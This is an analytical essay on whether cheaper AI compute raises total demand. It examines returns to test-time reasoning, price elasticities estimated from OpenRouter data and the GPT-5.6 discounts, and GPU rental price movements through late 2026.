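More compute per question sometimes makes answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks designed to find such cases. In one, a model was told that it had an apple and an orange, given irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. The model tended to consider the simple answer and then return to the distracting numbers.

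The drop was much larger for DeepSeek R1, an open model. With five distracting statements, accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This comparison ranked five answers to each question by length, so confusion may have made the model both write more and get the answer wrong. On logic puzzles, how the length is set seems to matter. Some models solved more puzzles when the researchers asked for longer reasoning, but when models chose the length themselves, most were less accurate in their longer answers.

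Gema and colleagues had looked for failures, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. But later studies found one on ordinary benchmarks too. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) interrupted six open models at intervals and asked for their current answer. Accuracy peaked partway through the reasoning and was 5.6 to 13.4 points lower by the end, depending on the model. Some of that gap may be luck, because choosing the peak in hindsight favours moments when the model happened to score well.

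Accuracy peaks later on harder problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) put the peak at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviewed earlier experiments and also described accuracy rising and then falling. Much of the extra reasoning wastes tokens but does no other harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes it from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

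A buyer that knows roughly where the peak is can avoid the loss by setting a limit. The extra GPUs then have no value for that question. Conrad's claim of "always returns" is therefore false for a single line of reasoning, though a buyer might still gain by using the compute for separate attempts.

### Paying once or at every use

A developer can often get the same improvement by training a larger model or by running a smaller one for longer. Snell and colleagues compared the two at equal total compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating T tokens with it takes about 2NT, so a model 14 times as large needs 14 times as much compute for both. If the developer keeps the small model and uses the difference for inference, it can use 14 + 39 × D/T times as much compute on each question.

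This comes to about 258 times the compute per question when the model produces only 0.16 times as many tokens in use as it read in training, but only about 16 times when it produces 22 times as many. In the tests, extra inference usually worked better on easier questions and under light use, while the larger model usually did better on hard questions or under heavy use. The developer of a popular model therefore has a stronger reason to spend on training, because every user benefits from the same training run.

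In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord suggested as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training, though he warned that the benefit varies between tasks. Training costs the same however many people use the model, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question.

Suppose a developer can improve its answers equally with $100 million of extra training or one cent of extra inference per answer. Inference is cheaper up to 10 billion answers, which a service that gives a billion answers a day would reach in ten days. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that much depends on whether developers use the inference to serve customers or to train models inside the lab. The cost of inference used in training doesn't grow with customer use.

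For companies that rent out GPUs, the cost Ord describes is recurring demand. Epoch AI agrees with much of his argument but doubts that the cost will last, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. At the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI cautions that benchmark results may exaggerate this fall, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks.

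Better models often need less inference compute for the same work. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of designing analogue circuit layouts, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), on a test where agents investigate security incidents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and used about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models. On a set of hacking tasks, however, success rose with spending.

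The price of human work also limits how much compute is worth buying. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said he thought a person hired online would solve one of the puzzles OpenAI had used to test a preview of its o3 model for less than $5. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had proposed a measure for such comparisons called the expenditure horizon. This is the level of spending above which a person becomes cheaper than an AI agent at improving a project. In METR's early results, from a contest to train a small language model quickly, the agents' performance was underwhelming.

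Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal over time. In a programming contest, two agents' progress flattened within days, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them. In such a case, an agent's last million tokens may still improve its solution, but the customer would get more by spending the money on a person.

### Proofs, translations and total demand

Mathematical proof suits test-time compute especially well because a computer can check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The Xena Project reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check.

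The model made progress on only about 9% of the open problems, but the failures do little harm if a checker can discard them. OpenAI could also run the model again on the remaining problems. A mathematician would still have to confirm that the computer-readable version of each problem matched the original.

Translation, unlike proof, usually gains little from more compute per question. A traveller reading a menu needs a short answer, which a good model probably gets right the first time. A second attempt would mostly differ in wording, and no program can reliably pick the better version. A publisher might pay for several drafts of a novel and an editor to choose among them, but most translations don't justify the expense. The medical test HealthBench may be closer to translation than to proof in this respect, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that their method or grading may have hidden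 some of the gains.

A company can need more GPUs every year even if the compute per use stays the same. The compute it needs for inference is the number of users multiplied by the number of uses per user and the compute per use. If the number of users doubles and each asks three times as many questions, the company needs six times as much compute. A website with the same growth would also need about six times as many CPUs. Of these three factors, only growth in compute per use can reflect returns to test-time compute.

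Compute per use can grow for several reasons. A user may want a better answer to the same question, upload a longer document, or set a bigger task. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. When a programmer asks for a whole application instead of a single function, compute per use can rise a thousandfold, mostly because there is more work to do. Growth in a provider's token count combines all of these changes with any reasoning that didn't improve the answer, so we can't use it to tell how much customers value extra compute on a given question.

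## Price changes as experiments: how token use responds

To learn how customers respond to cheaper tokens, economists look for cases where the price changed while the product and its customers stayed the same, because growth in token use alone does not show that response. Such cases are rare. Prices often fall when a better model appears, which gives customers a second reason to change what they buy.

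Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, because it publishes each model's price and daily use. Nagle and Yue (2025) put OpenRouter's share of the market for running language models at just under 1%, and its customers include an unusually large number of start-ups and programmers.

### Several sellers of the same model

Anyone with enough GPUs can download an open model and charge others to use it, so the most popular open models have ten or more sellers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the differences between these sellers' prices to estimate an elasticity. Closed models could not be used for this estimate because the sellers of a given closed model all charge nearly the same price and rarely change it.

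The data contain 32,539 observations, each recording one seller's price and token count for one model on one day. The regression relates the logarithm of tokens to the logarithm of price, so the coefficient on price is the elasticity, which is negative because use falls when the price rises. The regression also controls for each seller's speed, the delay before the first token and the longest text the seller accepts.

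With controls only for the date, the estimated elasticity was −0.55. This probably understates the response to price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Controlling for the model gave an estimate of −1.08. In the final version, Demirer and colleagues compared sellers of the same model on the same day, allowed for any lasting advantage one seller had over another, and estimated an elasticity of −1.11. At that elasticity, a seller that cut its price by 10% could expect about 12% more tokens. The standard error was 0.22, so the true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to −1.5.

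Demirer and colleagues read their elasticity estimate of 1.11 as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run, even though it is above one. When one seller cuts its price, some of the tokens it gains come from rivals, as with GPU clouds, so the elasticity of the whole market must be smaller. If more than about a tenth of the added tokens came from rivals, the market elasticity is below one.

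This argument fails if the estimate for a single seller is far too low, and there are reasons to suspect that it is. An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly small for sellers of an identical model. If buyers of tokens were as ready to switch sellers as Conrad says buyers of GPUs are, a 10% price difference would make most of them switch. Sellers may also raise their prices when their GPUs are busy, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully eliminate this problem. If the true figure for one seller were 5, it would be little help in judging whether the market's elasticity was above or below one.

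OpenRouter's software also complicates the estimate. Customers can pick a seller themselves or let the software choose one, partly on price. Some of the measured response to a price change therefore comes from the software moving requests between sellers rather than from customers wanting more tokens.

Demirer and colleagues did not settle how token use responds to price in the long run. A company may need months to decide whether to use AI at all, so it won't react to day-to-day price changes, but it may react to several years of falling prices. They considered the enormous growth in token use consistent with such a delayed response, though better models and wider awareness of them could also explain it.

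Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, subtitled *How Firms Buy and Sell AI*. Its abstract describes the fall in prices and the differences between models but mentions neither elasticities nor the Jevons paradox. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter post *KI ist anders*, the applications that turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy" except in a few industries. Customers who have yet to build anything can't respond much to a price cut, so today's elasticity could be a poor guide to the long run.

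### Closed models and the size of the market

Closed models handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter, so an estimate based only on open models omits most of the tokens. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, covers both kinds from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices barely moved in that time, so Lisk combined each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and treated each group as a single product with an average price. This gave 20 products and 456 weekly observations.

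The average price of a group of models can fall just because customers switch to a cheaper one within it. To avoid mistaking this for a price cut, Lisk predicted each group's price from the number and quality of competing products, then measured how use responded to the predicted price. The average elasticity was −0.78.

The result also depends on the market size that Lisk had to assume, which includes tokens customers could have bought elsewhere. The figure of −0.78 assumes a market twice OpenRouter's own volume. The elasticity is −1.10 if the market is 1.5 times that volume and −1.21 if it is 2.5 times. At three times, the calculation breaks down and implies that customers buy more when the price rises. Lisk advises treating the level as suggestive, which seems right because its magnitude can be above or below one depending on the assumed market size.

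An elasticity of 0.78 would also be odd for a company trying to maximize its current profit. It could raise its price by 1%, lose 0.78% of its sales, and collect more money while running fewer GPUs. Lisk suggests that developers may be keeping prices low to win customers who will find it hard to leave later.

Lisk's paper doesn't report an elasticity for OpenRouter as a whole, but its equations imply that if every price fell by 1%, total use would rise by only about 0.1%. (This is the model's price coefficient, 0.21, multiplied by one half, the share of the market assumed to lie outside OpenRouter.) This figure is weak evidence because Lisk's method removes any change that affects all products in the same week, so it can't measure the response to an across-the-board price cut.

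### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A much larger price change came in the summer of 2026. On July 9, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (the cheapest). From July 27 to August 14, customers who used Terra or Luna through OpenRouter got 50% off. On July 30, OpenAI cut its own prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Together, the two reductions came to about 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. Sol stayed at full price until August 17.

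OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compared average daily use during the discount with average daily use from July 8 to 26. Use rose 5.6-fold for Terra, 13.8-fold for Luna and only 11% for Sol. The table shows what these figures imply for spending and elasticity.

| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Original price per million input / output tokens | $2.50 / $15 | $1 / $6 |
| Price with both reductions | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.60 |
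| Daily tokens, compared with before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times |
| Customers' spending, compared with before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Implied elasticity | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Implied elasticity, allowing for Sol's growth | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which use grew divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price fell. Terra's use grew by a factor of 5.6 and its price fell by a factor of 2.5, so its elasticity is ln 5.6 / ln 2.5, or about 1.9. For the first three days, customers had only the 50% discount. Adjusting for this raises Luna's elasticity to about 1.2 and leaves Terra's at 1.9.

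So customers spent more on both models after the prices fell, and spending on Terra more than doubled. Terra's discounted price equaled Luna's original price, so customers who had been willing to pay for Luna could now get the better model for the same money. This may partly explain why demand for Terra rose more.

This is a better experiment than most because Sol serves as a control. Use of a new model often climbs in the first weeks after launch, which made up almost all of the comparison period. Sol came out on the same day and its use hardly grew, so OpenRouter attributes the rest of the increase to the discounts. Sol's use also jumped at once when it got its own 50% discount on August 17. Sol is an imperfect control, though, because some of its customers may have switched to Terra or Luna, which would have held its growth down.

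Token use after August 14 is harder to explain as a simple response to price. The 50% discount ended, doubling the prices of Terra and Luna, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. If the mix of the two models stayed the same, spending rose about 2.8-fold. In a post on X, OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. The discount may have persuaded these customers to build something on the new models, in which case the response to price was delayed and lasting. Or they may have planned to use the models anyway. A few customers that large could also have distorted the earlier figures.

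Most customers were much less committed. Of the more than 100,000 who used Terra or Luna during the discount, about 32% used either model again in the following six days, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Some of those who did not return in that period may have needed the models only occasionally and come back later.

### Switching or new demand

The effect on total demand depends on where the added tokens came from. Terra and Luna's combined share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while other developers' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. OpenRouter concluded that about three-quarters of the gain came from OpenAI's competitors.

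But competitors can lose share without losing customers. Most handled more tokens during the discount than before it, although Anthropic did not, and their share fell because OpenAI's use grew faster. If total use on OpenRouter rose by 12%, which roughly fits the published figures, use of all models other than Terra and Luna rose by about 4%. Terra and Luna's entire gain was new demand if use of the other models would have risen by 4% without the discounts, and switching if it would have risen by 12%.

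In Lisk's data, weekly use on OpenRouter tripled between late August 2025 and late February 2026, which is growth of about 12% every 19 days, the length of the discount. If use would have grown at that pace anyway, the discounts added almost nothing to the total. This estimate is rough, because growth may have slowed by the summer and a small change in the assumed pace would completely change the result.

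Some of the new use may also have come from customers who normally buy from OpenAI directly, since the 50% discount applied only through OpenRouter. That shift would increase use on OpenRouter without increasing total use across the market. OpenRouter also has an interest in how people read these results, because it charges 5.5% on the credits customers buy and so earns more whenever a price cut leads them to spend more in total.

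New model releases give some further evidence on switching. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, according to Demirer and colleagues. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, both cheap and fast, gained many users without a visible drop in use of other leading models. Demirer and colleagues concluded that Grok Code Fast 1 had enlarged the market. xAI had made deals with the makers of coding programs, one of which offered the model free, so part of this new demand was a response to a price of zero. Another part may have come from programmers who had been using AI outside OpenRouter.

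*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, likewise found some evidence of the Jevons paradox among cheap, fast models. People used them for longer texts and more attempts, and put them into more products. But the study described overall demand as inelastic, partly because many customers used expensive models heavily. This comparison between models has the same weakness as the estimate of −0.55, because the expensive models were usually better.

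### Which uses call for better models

Few customers on OpenRouter buy the best model they can get. Most would do so if returns to capability were large for everyone. Demirer and colleagues ranked models by an index that combines eight benchmarks. In December 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7. Among tokens from models with a known score, nine-tenths came from models at about 0.6 or below, and the median score was 0.44.

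Model scores and prices varied widely by use. Customers who wanted help with programming used models with an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Translation customers paid $0.17 per million input tokens, while those working on search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) paid $1.40.

Most translation customers apparently don't think it's worth paying several times as much for a better model, which fits the earlier point that a second attempt at a translation rarely adds much. Their demand for better translation is saturated at current prices, but many of them would presumably take the best model if it cost the same as the one they use now.

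These averages can mislead. Legal customers paid $0.16 per million input tokens, the least of any of these groups, even though mistakes in a contract can be expensive. They may have been using AI for simple jobs such as sorting documents. Programming accounted for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent tokens, so the many uses that need little capability don't determine total token use.

Larger companies have behaved similarly. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, reported in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that the most capable models' share of its customers' tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August 2026 to 45% in September, which was still higher than at the start of July. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for their employees because they found them good enough for most work.

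### Why the average price held steady

These signs of saturation contrast with how customers responded to cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years, so a company satisfied with GPT-4 could have cut its bill by 99.9%. Yet the average price that OpenRouter customers paid for input tokens stayed close to $1 per million throughout 2025. The average for output tokens ranged from about $2 to $4 per million, and *Tokens Aren't Fungible* argues that it rose over the year, probably because of the Claude 4 models that Anthropic released in May.

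The average price per token held steady because customers moved to better models as prices fell. The median score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during the year. The journal version of the study, as quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, compares this to the history of personal computers, where buyers mostly got better machines and only modestly lower prices. When the average price per token is steady, spending grows as fast as the number of tokens.

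This is some of the better evidence for Conrad's view, because it suggests that many customers preferred more capability to a smaller bill. But an average can also stay level without any customer upgrading. If programmers, who use more expensive models, make up a growing share of the total, that offsets price cuts for everyone else.

The pattern changed in 2026. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. Token use had to rise 69% to keep spending constant. Ramp reported that use was growing but might not be growing fast enough. Among the 1% of companies that spend the most on AI per employee, median spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 a month. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that this group supplies about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue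 from businesses.

The August figure covers only one month, when many engineers take holidays, and the group is small. Ramp had also just revised its July figure from about $7,400 to nearly $8,000, so the August figure could rise too. A month earlier, Ramp's chief economist, Kharazian, had written in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that companies were still increasing their spending.

These figures can't be used to calculate a price elasticity, because customers partly chose the price they paid. When a company switches from an expensive model to a cheap one, its average price and its spending both fall, even if no seller has changed a price. The company may have switched only because the cheaper model had become good enough, but the result looks like inelastic demand for tokens.

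### Falling costs and the Jevons paradox

The price per token is also a poor measure of what customers get, because a newer model may need far fewer tokens for the same job. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) instead estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes an example from the report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

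Estimates of how fast prices fall vary with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, and cites earlier estimates for individual tests that range from about 3-fold to 25-fold. All of these estimates are for the lowest price of a given result, and many customers pay more.

Businesses' monthly spending on AI quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026 despite these price falls, according to Ramp (2026). If the price of a given result fell 13-fold over the same year, businesses bought 52 times as many results. If the lower price caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.5, well above the threshold of 1 for the Jevons paradox.

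But many companies were using AI seriously for the first time that year, and models could do things that no earlier model could do at any price. If these causes alone would have quadrupled purchases at unchanged prices, the lower price accounts for the remaining 13-fold increase and the elasticity is exactly one. If they would have increased purchases more than fourfold, the elasticity is below one. The threshold is fourfold however far the price fell, because spending quadrupled. Nobody has measured how much demand would have grown without the price cuts.

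For GPUs, the threshold of one applies only when the price falls because each token takes less computing. When the price falls because hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept lower margins, each added token needs as much GPU time as before. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing, so cheaper hardware probably explains only a small part of the decline. More efficient models and software must explain much of the rest, but competition also matters.

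Luna's price cut seems to have resulted from both greater efficiency and market pressure. OpenAI attributed it to years of efficiency improvements. It reported that rewritten software had recently helped reduce the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%, and that token generation had become more than 15% more efficient. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) described pressure from cheaper Chinese models and increasingly price-conscious customers. The extra 50% off through OpenRouter was a temporary promotion and didn't reflect a change in the computing needed for each token.

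If the computing needed for each Luna token had fallen by 20%, for example, the 13.8-fold rise in use would have required about 11 times as much GPU time for Luna, although customers spent only 1.4 times as much. Any customers who switched from other models would have freed up GPUs elsewhere. A price war can therefore increase the need for GPUs while leaving the companies that run them with less money to pay for each one.

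## GPU rental prices from 2023 to 2026

In a competitive market, the hourly rent for a GPU settles near what that hour is worth to the customer who would stop renting first if the price rose. Rents should therefore measure the marginal value of compute more directly than token prices do. But rents also depend on how many GPUs are available, how easily customers can borrow money and who may legally rent, and all of these changed between 2023 and 2026.

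Most published rental prices are for Nvidia chips. From oldest to newest, these are the A100, the H100, the H200 (an H100 with more memory), and the B200 and B300, both from the Blackwell generation. Large numbers of chips from the next generation, Rubin, are due in 2027.

### How GPUs are rented

A customer who rents on demand pays by the hour and can leave at any time. The provider sets a price and seldom changes it, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). When demand rises, idle machines fill up first, and the provider raises the price only once it is confident they will stay full. An on-demand price can therefore stay flat for months while available GPUs become scarcer.

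Most rental spending is under longer contracts, which are negotiated privately. Start-ups and smaller AI labs typically sign for one to three years. The largest labs sign for four or five years and rent whole clusters, often of 24,000 GPUs or more. GPU clouds like these contracts because they can borrow against them. Sometimes a big cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon signs the contract and then rents the GPUs to a lab, so that lenders rely on the big company's credit rather than the lab's.

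The rent on a five-year GPU contract reflects what both sides expected when they signed it. Rents on one-year contracts respond faster to a shortage, because smaller customers sign them, as do large customers that have run short of GPUs.

### Why the indexes disagree

In mid-October 2026, the hourly price of renting an H100 was $2.74 by one index and $3.53 by another measure (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The lower figure came from completed rentals at GPU clouds, with more weight on the larger deals. The higher figure was the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates. Customers who rent many GPUs can usually negotiate a price below the advertised rate.

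SemiAnalysis publishes two H100 series that differ even more. For one, it surveys over 100 buyers, sellers and other market participants each month about one-year contracts. The other is a composite of survey answers and prices collected from clouds and marketplaces, with more weight given to the biggest clouds (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*). The survey ranges in the table cover the middle half of the answers.

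| Period | Composite, per hour | One-year contracts, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the midpoint for one-year contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite fell by four cents. The composite did not reflect the shortage because on-demand H100s had sold out by February, and nobody could rent them at the advertised prices.

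The survey is probably the better guide to what most customers pay, but SemiAnalysis also helps arrange rentals and supplements the survey with deals it worked on.

### The fall to $1.70

On-demand rents for the H100 peaked at more than $8 an hour and had dropped about 70% by late 2025, according to *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Silicon Data put the H100's rent at $2.10 an hour on December 17, 2025. Rents on one-year contracts, which never came close to $8, fell 43%, from about $3 an hour in 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025.

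Rents fell over those two years even though more compute kept improving AI models. Suppose that customers as a group spend a fixed amount on renting GPUs (a price elasticity of demand of one). A 43% fall in rent then requires the supply of GPU-hours to grow by 75%. If customers' budgets also double, supply has to grow to three and a half times its starting level. Rents could therefore nearly halve even while AI developers wanted every GPU they could afford.

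We also can't infer the elasticity from the fall in rents. With budgets unchanged, rents would fall by the same amount if GPU-hours rose 45% at an elasticity of two-thirds or tripled at an elasticity of 2. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how much demand would have grown if rents had stayed constant.

The rent for one chip model also differs from the price of compute. If a B200 does the work of two H100s, renters will pay at most half a B200's rent for an H100, unless B200s are unavailable. According to SemiAnalysis, most people in the industry expected before late 2025 that H100 rents would fall considerably as cheaper Blackwell compute arrived, but rents began to rise instead.

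### The rise in 2026

SemiAnalysis attributed the rise in rental prices mainly to demand from AI agents, image and video generators, and companies running open models. By March 2026, half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for an order of 64. Some customers were subletting parts of their clusters.

Supply problems contributed too. Contract prices for two kinds of server memory chip were four to five times what they had been a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Large labs also renewed their contracts for older H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips did not become available to smaller customers.

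Scarce memory can't explain the whole rise in rents, because the number of GPUs in use was also growing. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026. When rents and the number of GPUs rise together, customers must want more GPUs than before at any given rent. This could be because there are more customers or because existing ones have found new uses. Rents for web servers would also rise if the number of visitors grew faster than the supply of CPUs.

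The sold-out market is somewhat better evidence for Conrad's view, because a customer turned away at the going price must value an hour of GPU time at more than that price. But customers who already had on-demand GPUs refused to give them up, perhaps for fear of not getting them back, so some of the apparent shortage may have come from customers holding GPUs they did not need at the time.

SemiAnalysis argued that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. That return is an average over all of a customer's use, and the last hour rented may return much less. SemiAnalysis also called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)". If that is right, customers' total spending on GPUs rises and falls with rents, whereas the Jevons paradox requires spending to rise when rents fall.

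Rents kept rising into the autumn. The technology site Digital Citizen reported that the B200 rose from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August, and that the A100, though two generations old, was also getting more expensive. On the index of Ornn, a trading platform for compute, the H100 reached $3.28 on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier. The Korean report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributed the increase to a shortage of newer chips, which pushed customers towards older ones.

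It also warned that the H100's rent had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within 30 days. The completed-deal index that EconoTimes cited was at about $2.62 in mid-September, judging by its later change. Either rents fell by a fifth in nine days or two measures of actual rentals differed substantially, so single readings of this market are unreliable.

Rents and token prices also moved in opposite directions. From late August to late November, Ornn's B200 index rose 48%, while the price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. A B200 would have to produce about 2.9 times as many tokens per hour to keep its rent at the same share of token revenue. Better software may have provided part of that increase, and customers may also have moved to cheaper models. Otherwise, the seller earns less per token.

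### The reversal in November 2026

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks, according to a summary of the article by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe (财联社), *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless, had rented B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below the average October rent.

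Short-term rents fell less. The table gives Ornn's figures for completed deals, with the peaks worked out from the reported falls.

| GPU | September 7 | Autumn peak | Late November | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | about $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $6.75 | about $9.95 | $9.07 | 9% |
| B300 | not reported | about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |

Even after the fall, the B200 rented for about a third more than in early September and the H200 for 43% more. Silicon Data's figures show that short-term B200 rents rose 28% from May to November, while rents rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts (TMTPost, *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, December 4).

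The short-term figures can both be right, because rents can rise for five months and then lose part of the gain. The contract figures are harder to reconcile. If 24-month rents fell 30 to 40% and were still 14% above their May level, they must have peaked at 63 to 90% above it. More likely, the two sources cover different deals. The Information's figure covers only some chips and probably includes longer contracts, and a November average would include deals signed before most of the fall.

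Rents on long contracts should also fall first when customers expect supply to grow. Someone signing a three-year contract in November 2026 has to consider what GPUs will cost in 2028. In June, JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would reach 23.3 million in 2027, 43% more than in 2026. But the investor Tunguz (2026) had found in the spring that short-term rents led contract rents by about 90 days.

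### SpaceX and Anthropic

On November 24, SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown", according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The most widely reported sign was a price cut by SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its data centres around Memphis. SpaceX had lowered its rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, a cut of 20 to 35%. Small customers now paid about the same rate as Anthropic and Google did for large clusters.

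They had paid a premium because GPUs were hard to find, and that premium was now gone. But the old price was above the B300's peak on Ornn's index, and the new one was close to the B300's late-November rent, so SpaceX may just have been catching up with the market. It also had a reason to cut its price early, since most of its contracts are short and many new chips will arrive in 2027.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering the GPUs to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. That was 23% below the current H200 rent on Ornn's index but above the September rent of $4.56.

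This cluster is a small part of what Anthropic rents. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 GPUs cost about $180 million a month. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once all the contracted capacity is running, according to *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) on the Chinese technology site ITHome. A company that gives up older chips while receiving newer ones doesn't necessarily want less compute.

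The larger contract can end on 90 days' notice after early 2027. Anthropic executives told financial analysts in November that the contract would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic was very likely to rent much more and that Google had also asked for more. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a contract that runs to June 2029.

Musk also disputed that rents were falling in general. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said prices had dropped for groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but risen, in some cases significantly, for tightly connected clusters. Large training runs need such clusters, so this difference could arise if the shortage had eased for most uses but not for training. However, SpaceX benefits if rents appear high, and a growing share of newer chips would raise its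 average rent even if no customer's rent went up.

### Why rents fell

A new American export rule that stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres probably played a part. SemiAnalysis expected some of those chips to go to the United States instead. The added supply would lower American rents without any change in what compute is worth, since the Chinese companies presumably still want it but can no longer legally rent it in Southeast Asia.

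Lenders had also become more cautious. An analyst at Goldman Sachs noted that CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to a record low and that the financing arm of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a server maker, would not lend to specialist AI cloud start-ups. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of an earlier Cailianshe report, explained that smaller GPU clouds often borrow against their chips. When rents fall, the same chips secure a smaller loan, so these clouds can buy fewer new ones.

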